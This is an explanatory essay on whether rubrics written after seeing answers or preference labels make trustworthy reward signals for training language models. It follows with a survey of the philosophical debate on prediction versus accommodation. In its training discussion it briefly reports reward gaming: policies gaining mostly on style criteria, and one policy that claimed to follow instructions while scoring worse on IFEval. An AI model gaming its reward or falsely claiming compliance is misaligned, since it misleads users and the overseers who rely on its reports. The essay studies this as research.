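# Whether evaluation criteria written after seeing the answers can be trusted as reward signals

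## What are criteria written after the answers, and how do they become rewards?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. It first learns to predict the next word across many documents, and developers then train it further to make its replies useful. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning. The model being trained (the policy) writes answers to users' requests (prompts), and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward). The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

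For a sum or a piece of code, a simple program can supply the reward by comparing the result with a known one or by running tests. Most requests cannot be checked this way. The older solution is to train a second model, the reward model, on many preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, labelled with the one an annotator preferred. The trained reward model then gives any new answer a single score. The annotator is often a person, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, let existing reward models pick the best and worst answers to their science and medical prompts.

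No one can tell from a reward model's score what the score is based on. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that such models tend to overfit. A rubric is an attempt to put the grounds for a score into words. It is a list of criteria, each a written requirement that an answer can meet or fail, and each criterion often carries a weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, long before language models. A judge, usually another language model, now applies the rubric in place of a teacher. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the prompt, one answer and one criterion, and predicts whether the answer meets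 the criterion.

For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to cover 5,000 conversations. Chen and colleagues give the cost of this work as the main reason for having language models write criteria instead. A model can read answers to the prompt before writing the criteria, and its instructions can include which answer won.

Suppose a user asks how to store cooked rice, and the annotator prefers answer A to answer B. Answer A is two sentences long and gives a safe time limit for putting the rice in the fridge. Answer B fills a page with headings, bullet points and a section on reheating, but partway through it says that rice keeps overnight on the counter if the pot has a lid. That advice is dangerous because bacteria in rice at room temperature can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy.

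### From a rubric to a reward

The judge's verdicts have to become one number before the training algorithm can use them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe summing the points for satisfied criteria as a common approach, and Gunjal and colleagues give the usual normalised form:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and w_j is the weight of criterion j. The value c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

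Suppose the rubric for the rice question has three criteria, weighted using Gunjal and colleagues' categories: "gives a safe time limit" is essential (1.0), "explains how to reheat the rice" is important (0.7) and "is concise" is optional (0.3). The weights sum to 2.0. Answer A meets the time limit and concision criteria, so it scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. Answer B meets only the reheating criterion, so it scores 0.7/2.0, or 0.35.

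That is a fair amount of credit for advice that could make someone ill. Designers deal with serious faults in different ways. Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall as something to avoid, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding it. Adding a fourth criterion, "avoids recommending the counter overnight", at their pitfall weight of 0.9 raises A to about 0.76 and lowers B to about 0.24. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead allow negative weights and divide the total by the positive weights alone, which would leave A at 0.65 and put B at −0.10. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels all the credit. In a looser method, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This method gave the best overall results in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments,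 though a weighted sum is easier to interpret.

Training then compares answers with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which several of these studies use, the policy writes a batch of answers to the same prompt (sixteen in Gunjal and colleagues' study). The algorithm subtracts the batch's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes A, B and two more answers, C and D. Answer C is one line of advice to leave the rice covered on the counter. Answer D is as long as B but gives the safe limit and explains reheating. Under the three-criterion rubric, C scores 0.15 and D scores 0.85, so the batch's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.27. The adjusted values are +1.30 for D, +0.56 for A, −0.56 for B and −1.30 for C. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to write answers D and A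 and less likely to write B and C.

A criterion that all four answers meet has no effect in this calculation, because it shifts and rescales every score alike and the standardising step removes both changes. Designers therefore want criteria that separate answers, and an obvious way to find them is to read the answers first. But Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that a writer who looks for contrasts may overlook requirements that all the answers in view satisfy, or that all of them violate. For instance, neither A nor B tells the user what to do with rice that has already been left out all night.

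### What the rubric writer has seen

Rubrics can be ordered by how much their writer had read before composing them, starting with the prompt-only rubric. Given only the rice question, a writer might ask for a time limit, a closed container and advice on reheating, but would probably not think to rule out the lidded pot. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) warns that such lists risk repeating the instruction item by item. Liu and Wang see an advantage in the same restriction. They tell their writer to keep a criterion only if it follows from the instruction or the type of task, and if good answers of quite different kinds could meet it.

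A writer may also see a reference answer, which the dataset treats as good. Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a patient with severe acidosis. The reference answer calculates a full bicarbonate dose of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends a cautious 150 over the first four hours. One of the two most heavily weighted criteria in the resulting rubric takes its figure directly from that answer, requiring a recommendation of about 150 over the same period. An answer that argued well for a different cautious dose would lose those points.

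Two other methods use a pool of sampled answers of mixed quality, and neither needs preference labels. In the *Checklists* study, four small models of different sizes answered each instruction, and a much larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of the sampled answers passes each criterion and uses those rates to guide which criteria to add and which to prune.

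A rubric written with two answers in view is pair-conditioned, and it matters a good deal whether the writer also knows the label. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) withholds it. The model first describes how the two answers differ in meaning, then turns the differences into weighted criteria. The method uses labels only to refine or validate the general guidelines behind this process. Such a rubric is label-blind, though Liu and Wang reserve the term for a writer who sees neither the label nor any rival answer. Given the rice pair, a writer that sees both answers but not the label would notice the length, the headings, the reheating section and the advice about the counter, and would have to work out for itself which of these count in an answer's favour.

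A label-aware writer, which is told which answer was preferred, has an easier task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a prompt that marks answer A as preferred over B and requires two to six criteria "such that A satisfies each rubric strictly more than B". The writer must file each criterion under a heading from a fixed list that includes safety and conciseness. Liu and colleagues also show their writer the ranking and ask for criteria that explain it. They then apply a consistency filter, which keeps a rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the known label.

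Finally, the answers may come from the policy being trained. Before each update, Rezaei and colleagues pair the current policy's answers with those of a control model, such as the policy before training, and a separate model writes criteria for differences the existing rubric misses. In their example, a question asks about testing for carbon dioxide, and the fixed rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds a needless remark about solubility in acid therefore scores the same as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to the gas. This kind of rubric overlaps with the others because it is defined by whose answers the writer reads. Jia and colleagues also write criteria for pairs of new policy answers once training starts.

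Answers can influence a rubric writer even if it doesn't see them when it writes. The finished rubric writer of Liu and colleagues reads only the prompt, but it was trained on label-aware rubrics, and Liu and Wang suspect that it may inherit their bias. Labels also affected Liu and Wang's prompt-only writer, through the selection of its training data. Of 41,388 preference pairs, Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 for which the rubric and the judge had ranked the preferred answer higher, and trained the writer on those.

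### Explaining, predicting and training

People use rubrics for three purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. The most modest purpose is to explain a verdict that somebody has already given. This is the stated aim of *CDRRM* (2026), whose rubric writer looks for the rubric that best explains the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. "Is concise" and "gives a safe time limit" explain the verdict on the rice pair equally well. Answer A meets both criteria and B fails both, so a judge using either one alone picks A, and either one passes a consistency filter. Brevity is no reason to trust what A says about rice, though it is a real virtue and some annotators may even have chosen A for it. If the two-sentence answer had been the one recommending the counter, it should have been rejected despite being short.

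Predicting verdicts on answers that were not used to write the rubric is harder. Philosophers of science draw much the same distinction between accommodation and prediction. The usual measure is preference accuracy, which *ExecRubrics* (2026) defines as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the strictly higher score. The two criteria give different results on answers C and D.

| Answer to the rice question | "Is concise" | "Gives a safe time limit" |
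|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | met | met |
| B: long, dangerous error | failed | failed |
| C: short, dangerous error | met | failed |
| D: long, correct | failed | met |

Suppose annotators always prefer a correct answer to a dangerous one. That gives three pairs besides the original: A over C, D over B and D over C. The time limit criterion picks the right answer in all three, while the concision criterion ties on the first two and picks the wrong answer in the third. The results differ this much only because the example includes a short wrong answer and a long right one. In a collection where the long answers were the wrong ones, "is concise" would predict new labels well, and preference accuracy would not reveal the problem.

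Training against a rubric requires even more of it, because the policy keeps producing new answers and the reward determines which kinds it produces more of. If "is concise" were the whole rubric, A and C would both score 1, B and D would both score 0, and the update would push the policy as hard towards the dangerous one-liner as towards the safe answer. Real rubrics have more criteria, but a policy can still improve mostly on the easy ones. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria. The mean rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Up to the best checkpoint, the largest gains were on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and fact remained unresolved.

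Liu and Wang measured several of these properties and found that a model could do well on one and poorly on another. Training their rubric writer further, with a reward for ranking known pairs correctly, raised its preference accuracy but lowered its agreement with experts' rubrics. They also used rival rubric-based reward models to train policies with GRPO. Among the reward models that judge answers in pairs, the most accurate produced a policy that stated that it was complying with the instructions. That policy did worse than its starting model on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions.

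## How do current systems turn known answers into a rubric?

A label-aware writer needs to know which answer was preferred, but the answers a policy produces during training have no recorded preferences. Systems with such a writer therefore work in two stages. They first build rubrics for pairs with known labels, then use those rubrics to get criteria for new answers. Liu and colleagues and *CDRRM* do this for text, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does it for generated and edited images. Jia and colleagues don't need two stages because their writer works without labels.

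### Where the known preferences come from

Liu and colleagues pool six public collections whose labels come from different sources. In UltraFeedback, where an AI model has already scored the answers, they take the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In a collection of prompts with checkable instructions, they label an answer preferred if it passes every programmed check and rejected if it fails any. The labels for the science and medical prompts come from reward models.

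These origins matter because the rubric writer has to explain whatever label it receives. If the label came from a reward model biased toward long answers, the writer would see a long answer marked as better and look for merits in it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets. *CDRRM* samples its training pairs, including science and medical prompts, from the dataset they released, so it probably inherits some of the same labels.

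*Auto-Rubric as Reward* produces its rubrics from as few as 100 labelled pairs of images, compared with 3,000 pairs for the rubric writer in *CDRRM*.

### Writing criteria that fit the label

Liu and colleagues give their rubric writer the prompt and either a preferred and a rejected answer or a longer ranked list. The writer first records the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a word limit, as "hard rules". It then compares the answers. For a pair, it is told to "identify all specific, concrete reasons why the chosen response is superior". Finally, it must turn each reason into a general "principle" that could apply to any subject. In the example given in the instructions, the writer may note while comparing that an answer correctly calls Zeus a myth, but a criterion that mentions Zeus is invalid.

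This last step keeps the writer from copying details out of the winning answer, as happened with the bicarbonate dose in the rubric of Gunjal and colleagues. But it can also remove details a judge needs. In the rice question, the writer could notice that answer B recommends leaving rice on the counter, but the finished criterion would have to be something like "gives accurate safety information", which would not help a judge that did not already know the advice was dangerous. The criterion "is concise" is already general, so this step would leave it unchanged.

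*CDRRM* argues against asking for criteria in one step. Most rubrics in the dataset of Liu and colleagues have at least seven criteria, and deleting a few at random before training a judge made almost no difference to its accuracy. *CDRRM* therefore has a model examine each answer separately before the rubric is written. The model picks the relevant dimensions from a list of eight that includes factual accuracy, safety, completeness and conciseness. For each dimension, it records whether the answer passes, how severe any failure is, a passage from the answer as evidence, and the part of the instruction that makes the point relevant. These findings form the answer's profile.

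A second call then writes the rubric from the two profiles. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified:

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\arg\max_{R}\;P\big(R \mid x,\ \Delta(\Gamma^{c},\Gamma^{r})\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, and Γ^c and Γ^r are the profiles of the chosen and rejected answers. The operator Δ joins the two profiles into one text, and P is the probability that the writing model assigns to a rubric R. The formula does not include the answers, so the rubric cannot reflect a fault missing from the profiles. Each hard rule must distinguish between the two answers, and a judge must be able to check it on one answer alone. The writing model must also use as few rules as possible.

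On the rice pair, this procedure should do better than a search for general principles. The profile of answer B would record a severe safety failure and quote the sentence about the lidded pot. Conciseness should not count, since a finding must trace back to the instruction and the user never asked for a short answer. In practice, the restriction is looser. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks for an executive summary of a website. The preferred answer is a single paragraph, and the rejected one is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. The resulting rubric has two hard rules: the summary must not break off, and it must not contain headings or bullet points that nobody requested. Few people would think to write the first rule in advance. The second depends on interpreting "executive summary" as a ban on formatting.

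How much the rubric writer in *CDRRM* is told about the label is less clear than the formula suggests. Its instructions forbid it to assume that either answer is better because of a label. But the form it fills in has a field for the expected winner, which the printed template sets to "A", and it must explain any case where its rubric predicts a different result. The form therefore gives the writer a strong hint about the verdict its rubric should reach.

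*Auto-Rubric as Reward* explicitly gives the preference label to the model that writes the rubric. This vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, sees the prompt and both images and explains why the preferred one is better. It must break the explanation into separate yes-or-no criteria without comparative wording, so that a judge could apply each criterion to a single image. It writes five candidate rubrics for every labelled pair.

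### The consistency filter

A model that is told which answer won may still write a rubric that doesn't favour the winner. The criteria may be too vague, or the losing answer may satisfy them better. All three label-aware systems therefore use a consistency filter, in which a judge applies each rubric to the original answers.

Liu and colleagues define the filter for a ranked list of any length. They take every pair that the list contains and calculate the share that the judge gets right:

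$$\frac{m}{n}\ \geq\ \tau,\qquad \tau=0.5$$

Here n is the number of pairs for the prompt, m is the number on which the judge's verdict matches the known label, and τ is the threshold that the share m/n has to reach. Four ranked answers make six pairs, so with a threshold of 0.5, a rubric is kept if the judge gets at least three of them right. A further condition then removes the pairs that the judge got wrong. If it got four right, the rubric enters the training data with those four pairs, and the other two are dropped. If a prompt has only two answers, there is one pair, so the share is either 0 or 1 and the judge must get that pair right.

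The judge's instructions influence which rubrics pass. The judge first chooses the most important criterion that it can verify without relying on opinion, such as a paragraph limit or a required format, and treats this as a "gatekeeper". It then goes through the whole rubric for both answers. A rubric may therefore pass largely because it contains one easily checked rule on which the answers differ, regardless of the quality of its other criteria.

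The choice of judge also matters, because a model may read its own criteria more generously than another model would. Liu and colleagues describe a method in which the same model writes the rubric and judges the answers, but in their settings they list GPT-4.1-Mini for writing rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for judging.

*CDRRM* applies the filter to single pairs and discards any rubric that leads the judge to the wrong answer. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* first tries to revise rubrics that fail. A verifier explains what went wrong, and a model revises the rubric, up to five times, until it supports the recorded preference. About 87 per cent of the rubrics passed at the first attempt, and the system finally discarded fewer than 4 per cent, so roughly a tenth were accepted only after being revised to match the recorded preference. The paper leaves open whether the verifier is shown which image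 won while it checks. If it is, it might approve rubrics too easily.

### From labelled pairs to new answers

The filtered rubrics were written for old answers, and systems use them to judge new ones in different ways. Liu and colleagues train a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters in the main version, to reproduce each rubric from the prompt alone, and a second model of the same size to compare two answers under a rubric. For new answers, the first model writes a rubric without seeing them, and the second uses it to pick the better one. A developer can store the rubric and reuse it for every later answer to that prompt.

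The finished rubric writer keeps from the original comparisons a general tendency to include certain criteria. In one published example, the prompt is to describe a vivid and unique character with strong imagery in fewer than two paragraphs. The resulting rubric has three hard rules, which restate the request, and five principles, including original expressions, a consistent tone and no unnecessary elaboration. Those principles would suit almost any piece of descriptive writing.

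To train a policy, Liu and colleagues have the judge choose the better answer in each pair, then apply direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, making the preferred answer in each more likely relative to the other. The policy learns only from the judge's overall choices, not from scores on individual criteria.

In *CDRRM*, the trained rubric writer reads the prompt and both new answers without a label, so its criteria can address a fault that nobody foresaw, such as a sentence that breaks off. But it learned only from rubrics that had passed a check for agreement with the known winner. It may therefore have learned to guess which answer is better and then write criteria to suit the guess. The judge would then apply a rubric that already favours one answer.

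*Auto-Rubric as Reward* merges the surviving rubrics into one. A language model groups related criteria by level, from overall impression to fine detail, and orders them by their predicted usefulness for telling better images from worse ones. The judge applies the resulting text to every prompt in the task, so the abstract's description of the rubrics as prompt-specific is true only of the candidates. The published version for image generation has ten themes with four tips each, covering matters such as believable anatomy, consistent shadows and legible lettering. Little in it is specific to any particular pair of images.

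During training the policy generates two images for each prompt, and the judge has to choose one, with no ties. The reward for image y against its rival y′ is:

$$r(x,y;y')=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the judge prefers } y\\ -0.1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The unequal values make the push towards the winner ten times as strong as the push away from the loser. They also mean one image earns the full reward even when both are poor.

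### Writing criteria without the label

In Jia and colleagues' system, the writer produces a new rubric for every comparison without seeing the label. A guideline they call the meta-rubric sets out how to choose criteria, which kinds take priority and which failures are never acceptable. They used labelled pairs to help refine this guideline beforehand, but it stays fixed during evaluation.

For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, the model first lists the differences in meaning, D. It then uses the guideline M to turn them into criteria c_k with weights w_k:

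$$D=\text{diff}(x,y,y'),\qquad \{(c_1,w_1),\dots,(c_K,w_K)\}=\text{adapt}(M,x,y,y',D)$$

Both functions stand for work done by an ordinary language model with no special training as a judge. For each criterion the model then gives a verdict v_k from −2 to 2. A positive number means that y is better on that criterion, a negative number that y′ is better, and 0 that they are equal. A separate calculation, outside the model, takes the weighted average:

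$$s(y,y')=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The differences between rice answers A and B, from the earlier example, might lead to three criteria, with invented weights: safe storage advice (5), help with reheating (2) and concision (1). If A receives verdicts of 2, −1 and 1 on these criteria, its score against B is the weighted average, (10 − 2 + 1)/8, or about 1.1. Anyone who disagrees with the score can see which verdict or weight to dispute.

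The system compares each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, because language models often favour an answer for its position. If the two results conflict, it records the pair as "Same". This happens often in training, where one policy writes all the answers, which tend to be similar. In the run that Jia and colleagues report, the share of "Same" verdicts rose from about 30 per cent to 45 per cent by step 70.

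Comparing every answer in a group with every other would be expensive. A group of sixteen contains 120 pairs, before any reversal of order. The system instead picks one answer from the group at random as an anchor and compares the other fifteen with it. Each answer's reward is its score against the anchor plus a term for requirements that a program or a known solution can check:

$$R(x,y)=s(y,y_0)+\gamma\sum_{c\in V}\phi_c(y)$$

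Here y_0 is the anchor, and V is the set of the prompt's checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The function φ_c equals +1 if the answer meets requirement c and −1 if it fails, and γ sets how much these checks count.

Since the criteria come from differences with the anchor, a different anchor can produce a different rubric. Suppose the anchor is B, the long answer with the dangerous advice, and the system compares it with C, the one-line answer that also recommends the counter. Both give the dangerous advice, so the list of differences would cover length and reheating but might omit safety. With the weights used above and verdicts of −1 for reheating and 1 for concision, C scores about −0.3, hardly worse than B. Answers A and D would still score much higher, because their comparisons with B include safety. If every answer in the group recommended the counter, however, no comparison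 would reveal the danger, and only the guideline's list of unacceptable failures could add it to the rubric.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that even without the label, a model that can see both answers may form a preference while it is still choosing criteria. They expect listing the differences and the separate calculation to reduce this risk but not remove it.

Writing fresh criteria is also slow. In their training run, scoring took 45 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for generating the answers, and the judge occupied 128 graphics processors. Systems that store a rubric don't have to write one for each comparison, but their criteria cannot adapt to what a new answer contains.

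| System and stage | What the writer sees | When the criteria become final | Which answers they score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, building the dataset | Prompt and answers in order of preference | Before the filter | The same answers |
| Liu and colleagues, in use | Prompt only | Before the judge reads a new answer | Any new pair for that prompt |
| *CDRRM*, building the dataset | Prompt and profiles of the chosen and rejected answers | Before the filter | The pair behind the profiles |
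| *CDRRM*, in use | Prompt and two unlabelled answers | Anew for each pair | The same pair |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, building the rubric | Prompt, two images and the label | On passing the filter, after up to five revisions | The same two images |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, in use | The rubrics that passed, for merging into one | Before policy training | Every new pair of images in the task |
| Jia and colleagues | Guideline, prompt and two unlabelled answers | Anew for each comparison | The same two answers |

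## Does evidence count for less when a theory was built to fit it?

A theory accommodates a piece of evidence if its author built it to fit that evidence. A theory predicts the evidence if it fits but was not built to do so. Predictivism is the view that a theory gains more support from evidence it predicted than from evidence it accommodated.

Douglas and Magnus introduce the question in *State of the field* with three scientists. The first derives a new prediction from her theory, and an experiment confirms it. The second collects some evidence and then changes her theory to fit it. The third does the same but keeps it secret, publicly predicts the result she already has, and then obtains it again. She has deceived people, but if accommodating known evidence supports a theory just as well as prediction does, what she hid makes no difference to how strongly anyone should believe the theory.

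In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, scientists often explained their observations with hypotheses about things nobody could see, and critics objected that a determined theorist could adjust such a hypothesis to fit any data. William Whewell, a philosopher and historian of science, answered that some of these hypotheses also correctly predicted surprising results, which could not happen by chance, so they must be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes his remark that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", but he thought scientific thinkers had no reason to put much stress on them.

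Whewell's conclusion was too strong. Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly put the earth at the centre of the universe, also made successful novel predictions. But Mill's dismissal doesn't explain why so many scientists have found such successes impressive. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes suggested that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other ground for it, whereas a hypothesis made only to fit the data has no other support. Keynes thought the credit belongs to that other ground rather than to the timing, so a mere guess is worth no more for having been made before the evidence that supports it. Much of the later debate is about whether prediction still has any value once those other grounds have been counted.

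### Two meanings of novelty

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a fact as a novel prediction of a theory only if nobody knew the fact when the theory appeared. Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each with a core of claims that its supporters never give up and surrounding assumptions that they revise when results go against them. He held that a programme makes progress only if each revision predicts some unexpected fact and experiments then confirm some of these predictions.

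Mercury's orbit is a problem for this definition. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory could explain, and astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein published general relativity. On a strict reading of the time criterion, general relativity gets less credit for explaining the shift than it would if nobody had yet measured it. But Worrall points out that all serious commentators count the shift as important support for the theory, at least as strong as any prediction of a new fact.

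In 1973 Elie Zahar therefore proposed asking instead whether the theorist used the fact to construct the theory, a test that John Worrall went on to develop. Zahar held that Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, so the theory predicted the orbit even though it was already known. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel, and "prediction" usually has this sense in the recent literature.

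Use-novelty works better for Mercury, but it is hard to establish. Anyone can check whether a measurement came before or after a theory. Checking whether a theorist used it requires knowing what they were thinking, and a theorist who knew a result may have tailored the theory to it without noticing. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions don't affect how well supported the theory is. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, argues that use-novelty leads back to the older criterion, because the safest evidence is evidence that did not yet exist and so could not have been used.

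### Can fitted evidence support a theory at all?

The most extreme form of predictivism gives no weight to evidence that a theory was built to fit. Ronald Giere defended it by arguing that facts built into a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a thousand tickets, putting each one back, and 620 are black. The obvious hypothesis is that 62 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, give or take three percentage points. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though it was made to fit them.

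Howson also found a confusion in Giere's argument. Once someone has stated the hypothesis, its content is fixed, and a given fact either contradicts it or doesn't. The experiment, however, could have produced a different result.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds a case in which the extreme view leads to absurdity. A scientist takes a hypothesis that has correctly predicted a long series of results and modifies it to cover one more, while keeping its fit with the others. Because the scientist designed the new version to fit all the results, the extreme view implies that it has no support, while the original, which fits fewer results, remains well supported.

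Few philosophers now hold that view. The remaining disagreement is between strong and weak predictivism. Strong predictivism holds that prediction matters in itself, so if two cases differ only in whether the theory predicted the evidence, the theory that did is better supported. Weak predictivism holds that prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a sound method or a theory without ad hoc adjustments. A weak predictivist who could observe that feature directly would not care whether the theory or the evidence came first.

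Strong predictivism conflicts with a principle many philosophers regard as basic, that support depends only on the theory, the evidence and the background knowledge that connects them. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, illustrates this with the example of general relativity, which implied that the sun bends starlight before anyone had observed the bending. If astronomers had measured it earlier and Einstein had used the measurement, the theory and the evidence would be exactly the same, so it would be strange to believe the theory less. Predictivism also seems to reward ignorance, since a theorist who avoided looking at some of the available evidence could later claim to have predicted it.

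### The forecaster and the coin

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, replied that the principle does not rule out predictivism. Support may well depend only on the total evidence, but that evidence can include how someone arrived at the theory. A thought experiment shows why this might matter. One person watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reads back the results, which look random, and predicts heads on the hundredth. Another person writes down all hundred results in advance, including heads on the hundredth, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The people Maher asked gave heads on the hundredth toss a probability of about one half in the first case and close to one in the second.

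Both forecasters end up with the same list, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. The successful predictions, however, are strong evidence that the person who made them has some reliable way of foreseeing the tosses. Reading back known results is no evidence of that. In symbols, Maher's thesis is:

$$P(H\mid M_H,E,\neg O)\;>\;P(H\mid M_H,E,O)$$

H is the full list of a hundred results, E is the first 99, and M_H means that the forecaster's method produced H. O means that the forecaster had E to work from. The inequality means that H is more probable if the forecaster did not have E.

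Maher proves this for a simplified case in which a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. The size of the advantage follows from the proof:

$$\text{advantage of prediction}=(1-\delta)(\rho_p-\rho_a)$$

Here ρ_p is the probability that the method is reliable if it predicted E, and ρ_a is the probability that it is reliable if it accommodated E. The probability that the rest of the list is right if the method is only guesswork is δ. For one toss of a fair coin, δ is one half.

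Suppose an observer initially believes that one forecaster in a thousand has a reliable method for predicting coin tosses. A guesser gets ten tosses right about once in a thousand attempts. After ten correct predictions, the observer should therefore consider skill and luck about equally likely, and the next forecast has about a 0.75 probability of being right. After twenty, the probability of skill is above 0.999. If the forecaster instead read the results of the same tosses from a list, the probability of skill is still one in a thousand, and the next forecast is about as likely to be right as a guess.

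The advantage disappears if the observer already knows how reliable the method is, because then ρ_p and ρ_a are equal. Hudson similarly argues that the accommodated forecast also deserves a high probability if the method was probably reliable to begin with. Maher also describes odd arrangements in which the result fails, though he thinks they are rare in science. For example, an experimenter might have tossed the coin beforehand and might hand over the first 99 results only if the hundredth was heads. Receiving the list would then be evidence for heads.

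Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev's 1871 periodic table, which contained 62 known elements. Mendeleev also described three more that ought to exist. Chemists were sceptical because they had a low opinion of searching for patterns among the elements. After two of the missing elements, gallium and scandium, were found, chemists became much more confident that the third would be too, even though the evidence for the pattern had grown only from 62 elements to 64. Maher concludes that the two discoveries impressed chemists because Mendeleev had predicted them, which showed that his method worked.

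Historians and philosophers dispute this account. Eric Scerri and Worrall examined how chemists received the table and denied that the timing of the discoveries mattered much. Douglas and Magnus think the question is unsettled, partly because the table also organised much familiar chemistry, so it is hard to tell which achievement persuaded people.

Marc Lange showed that a small change to the coin example removes most of its force. Suppose the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, and both forecasters say the hundredth will continue the pattern. It now makes little difference which forecaster saw the tosses beforehand. Lange's explanation is that a random-looking list is probably an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unconnected claims, so confirming some of them gives no reason to believe the others. But if someone predicts such a list correctly, there must be a connection that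 the rest of us have missed. Anyone can see the connection in the alternating list without such a prediction.

Lange's case is consistent with Maher's proof. The pattern makes the hundredth result very likely no matter who announces it, so δ is close to one and the advantage is close to zero. But the case limits what the proof shows. A record of prediction is valuable when a theory's content gives little indication of whether its parts belong together, but much less so when anyone can see from the content that they do. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, a reply to Maher, Worrall goes further and argues that Maher's account reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

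### The archer

Roger White gave a more general version of the argument from reliability that does not rely on coins. He and others argued that we need to explain why the theorist, out of all the theories available, chose one that implies the evidence. Whether a theory implies a piece of evidence is a matter of logic, so the theory's truth is not needed to explain the fit, even when nobody built the evidence into the theory.

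When a theory fits data it was not designed to fit, its success is some evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to lead to the truth. A theory designed to fit the data provides no such evidence, because the design already explains why the theorist chose a theory that fits. White compares the theorist to an archer, whose arrow in the bullseye is evidence of good aim unless the archer had some other way of making sure it would land there.

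White regards this as a strong form of predictivism, although on this account prediction still matters only as a sign of good aim. Even well-informed scientists cannot tell exactly how reliable their instruments, senses and rules for weighing evidence are, so a successful prediction remains informative to someone who knows the theory and all the evidence for it. This seems right about most real science, but it makes the advantage of prediction depend on how much remains unknown about the method.

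The archer comparison also depends on how many archers there are. Syrjänen argues that science is a long competition among many theorists, in which some false theories will correctly predict new evidence. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, one of them on average will get all ten right by luck. Somebody who hears only about that person may mistake luck for skill. The objection weakens White's argument most where failed predictions go unreported. It has less force against a theorist who makes many precise predictions and keeps being right, because each further success makes luck a worse explanation. Barnes's *The paradox of predictivism* gives the extreme example of a psychic who makes a long, precise series of predictions about a stranger's future, all of which come true. Barnes suggests that even the hypothesis that she is clairvoyant would then have reasonable support.

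### The temptation to fudge

Peter Lipton argues that a theorist who already knows the data may force a theory to fit them, at the expense of simplicity or coherence. A theorist making a prediction does not know the right answer in advance and so, in Lipton's words, has "no motive for fudging". Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober make a related argument about overfitting, in which a theory matches the random errors in its data as well as the underlying pattern.

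The phlogiston theory of eighteenth-century chemistry is a well-known case. It held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When it became clear that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fits the measurements, but nothing else was known to have negative weight, and many objects become lighter when they burn.

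One objection is that anyone can find the fault in the theory itself. A reader who sees that negative weight makes no sense doesn't need to know what the chemists had measured beforehand. Lipton answered that scientists judge coherence imperfectly, especially in their own work, so a theorist may sincerely regard a forced fit as a natural one. Colleagues who can't easily judge the fit for themselves then have reason to be more cautious about an accommodated result, just as they might be about a reference written by a relative.

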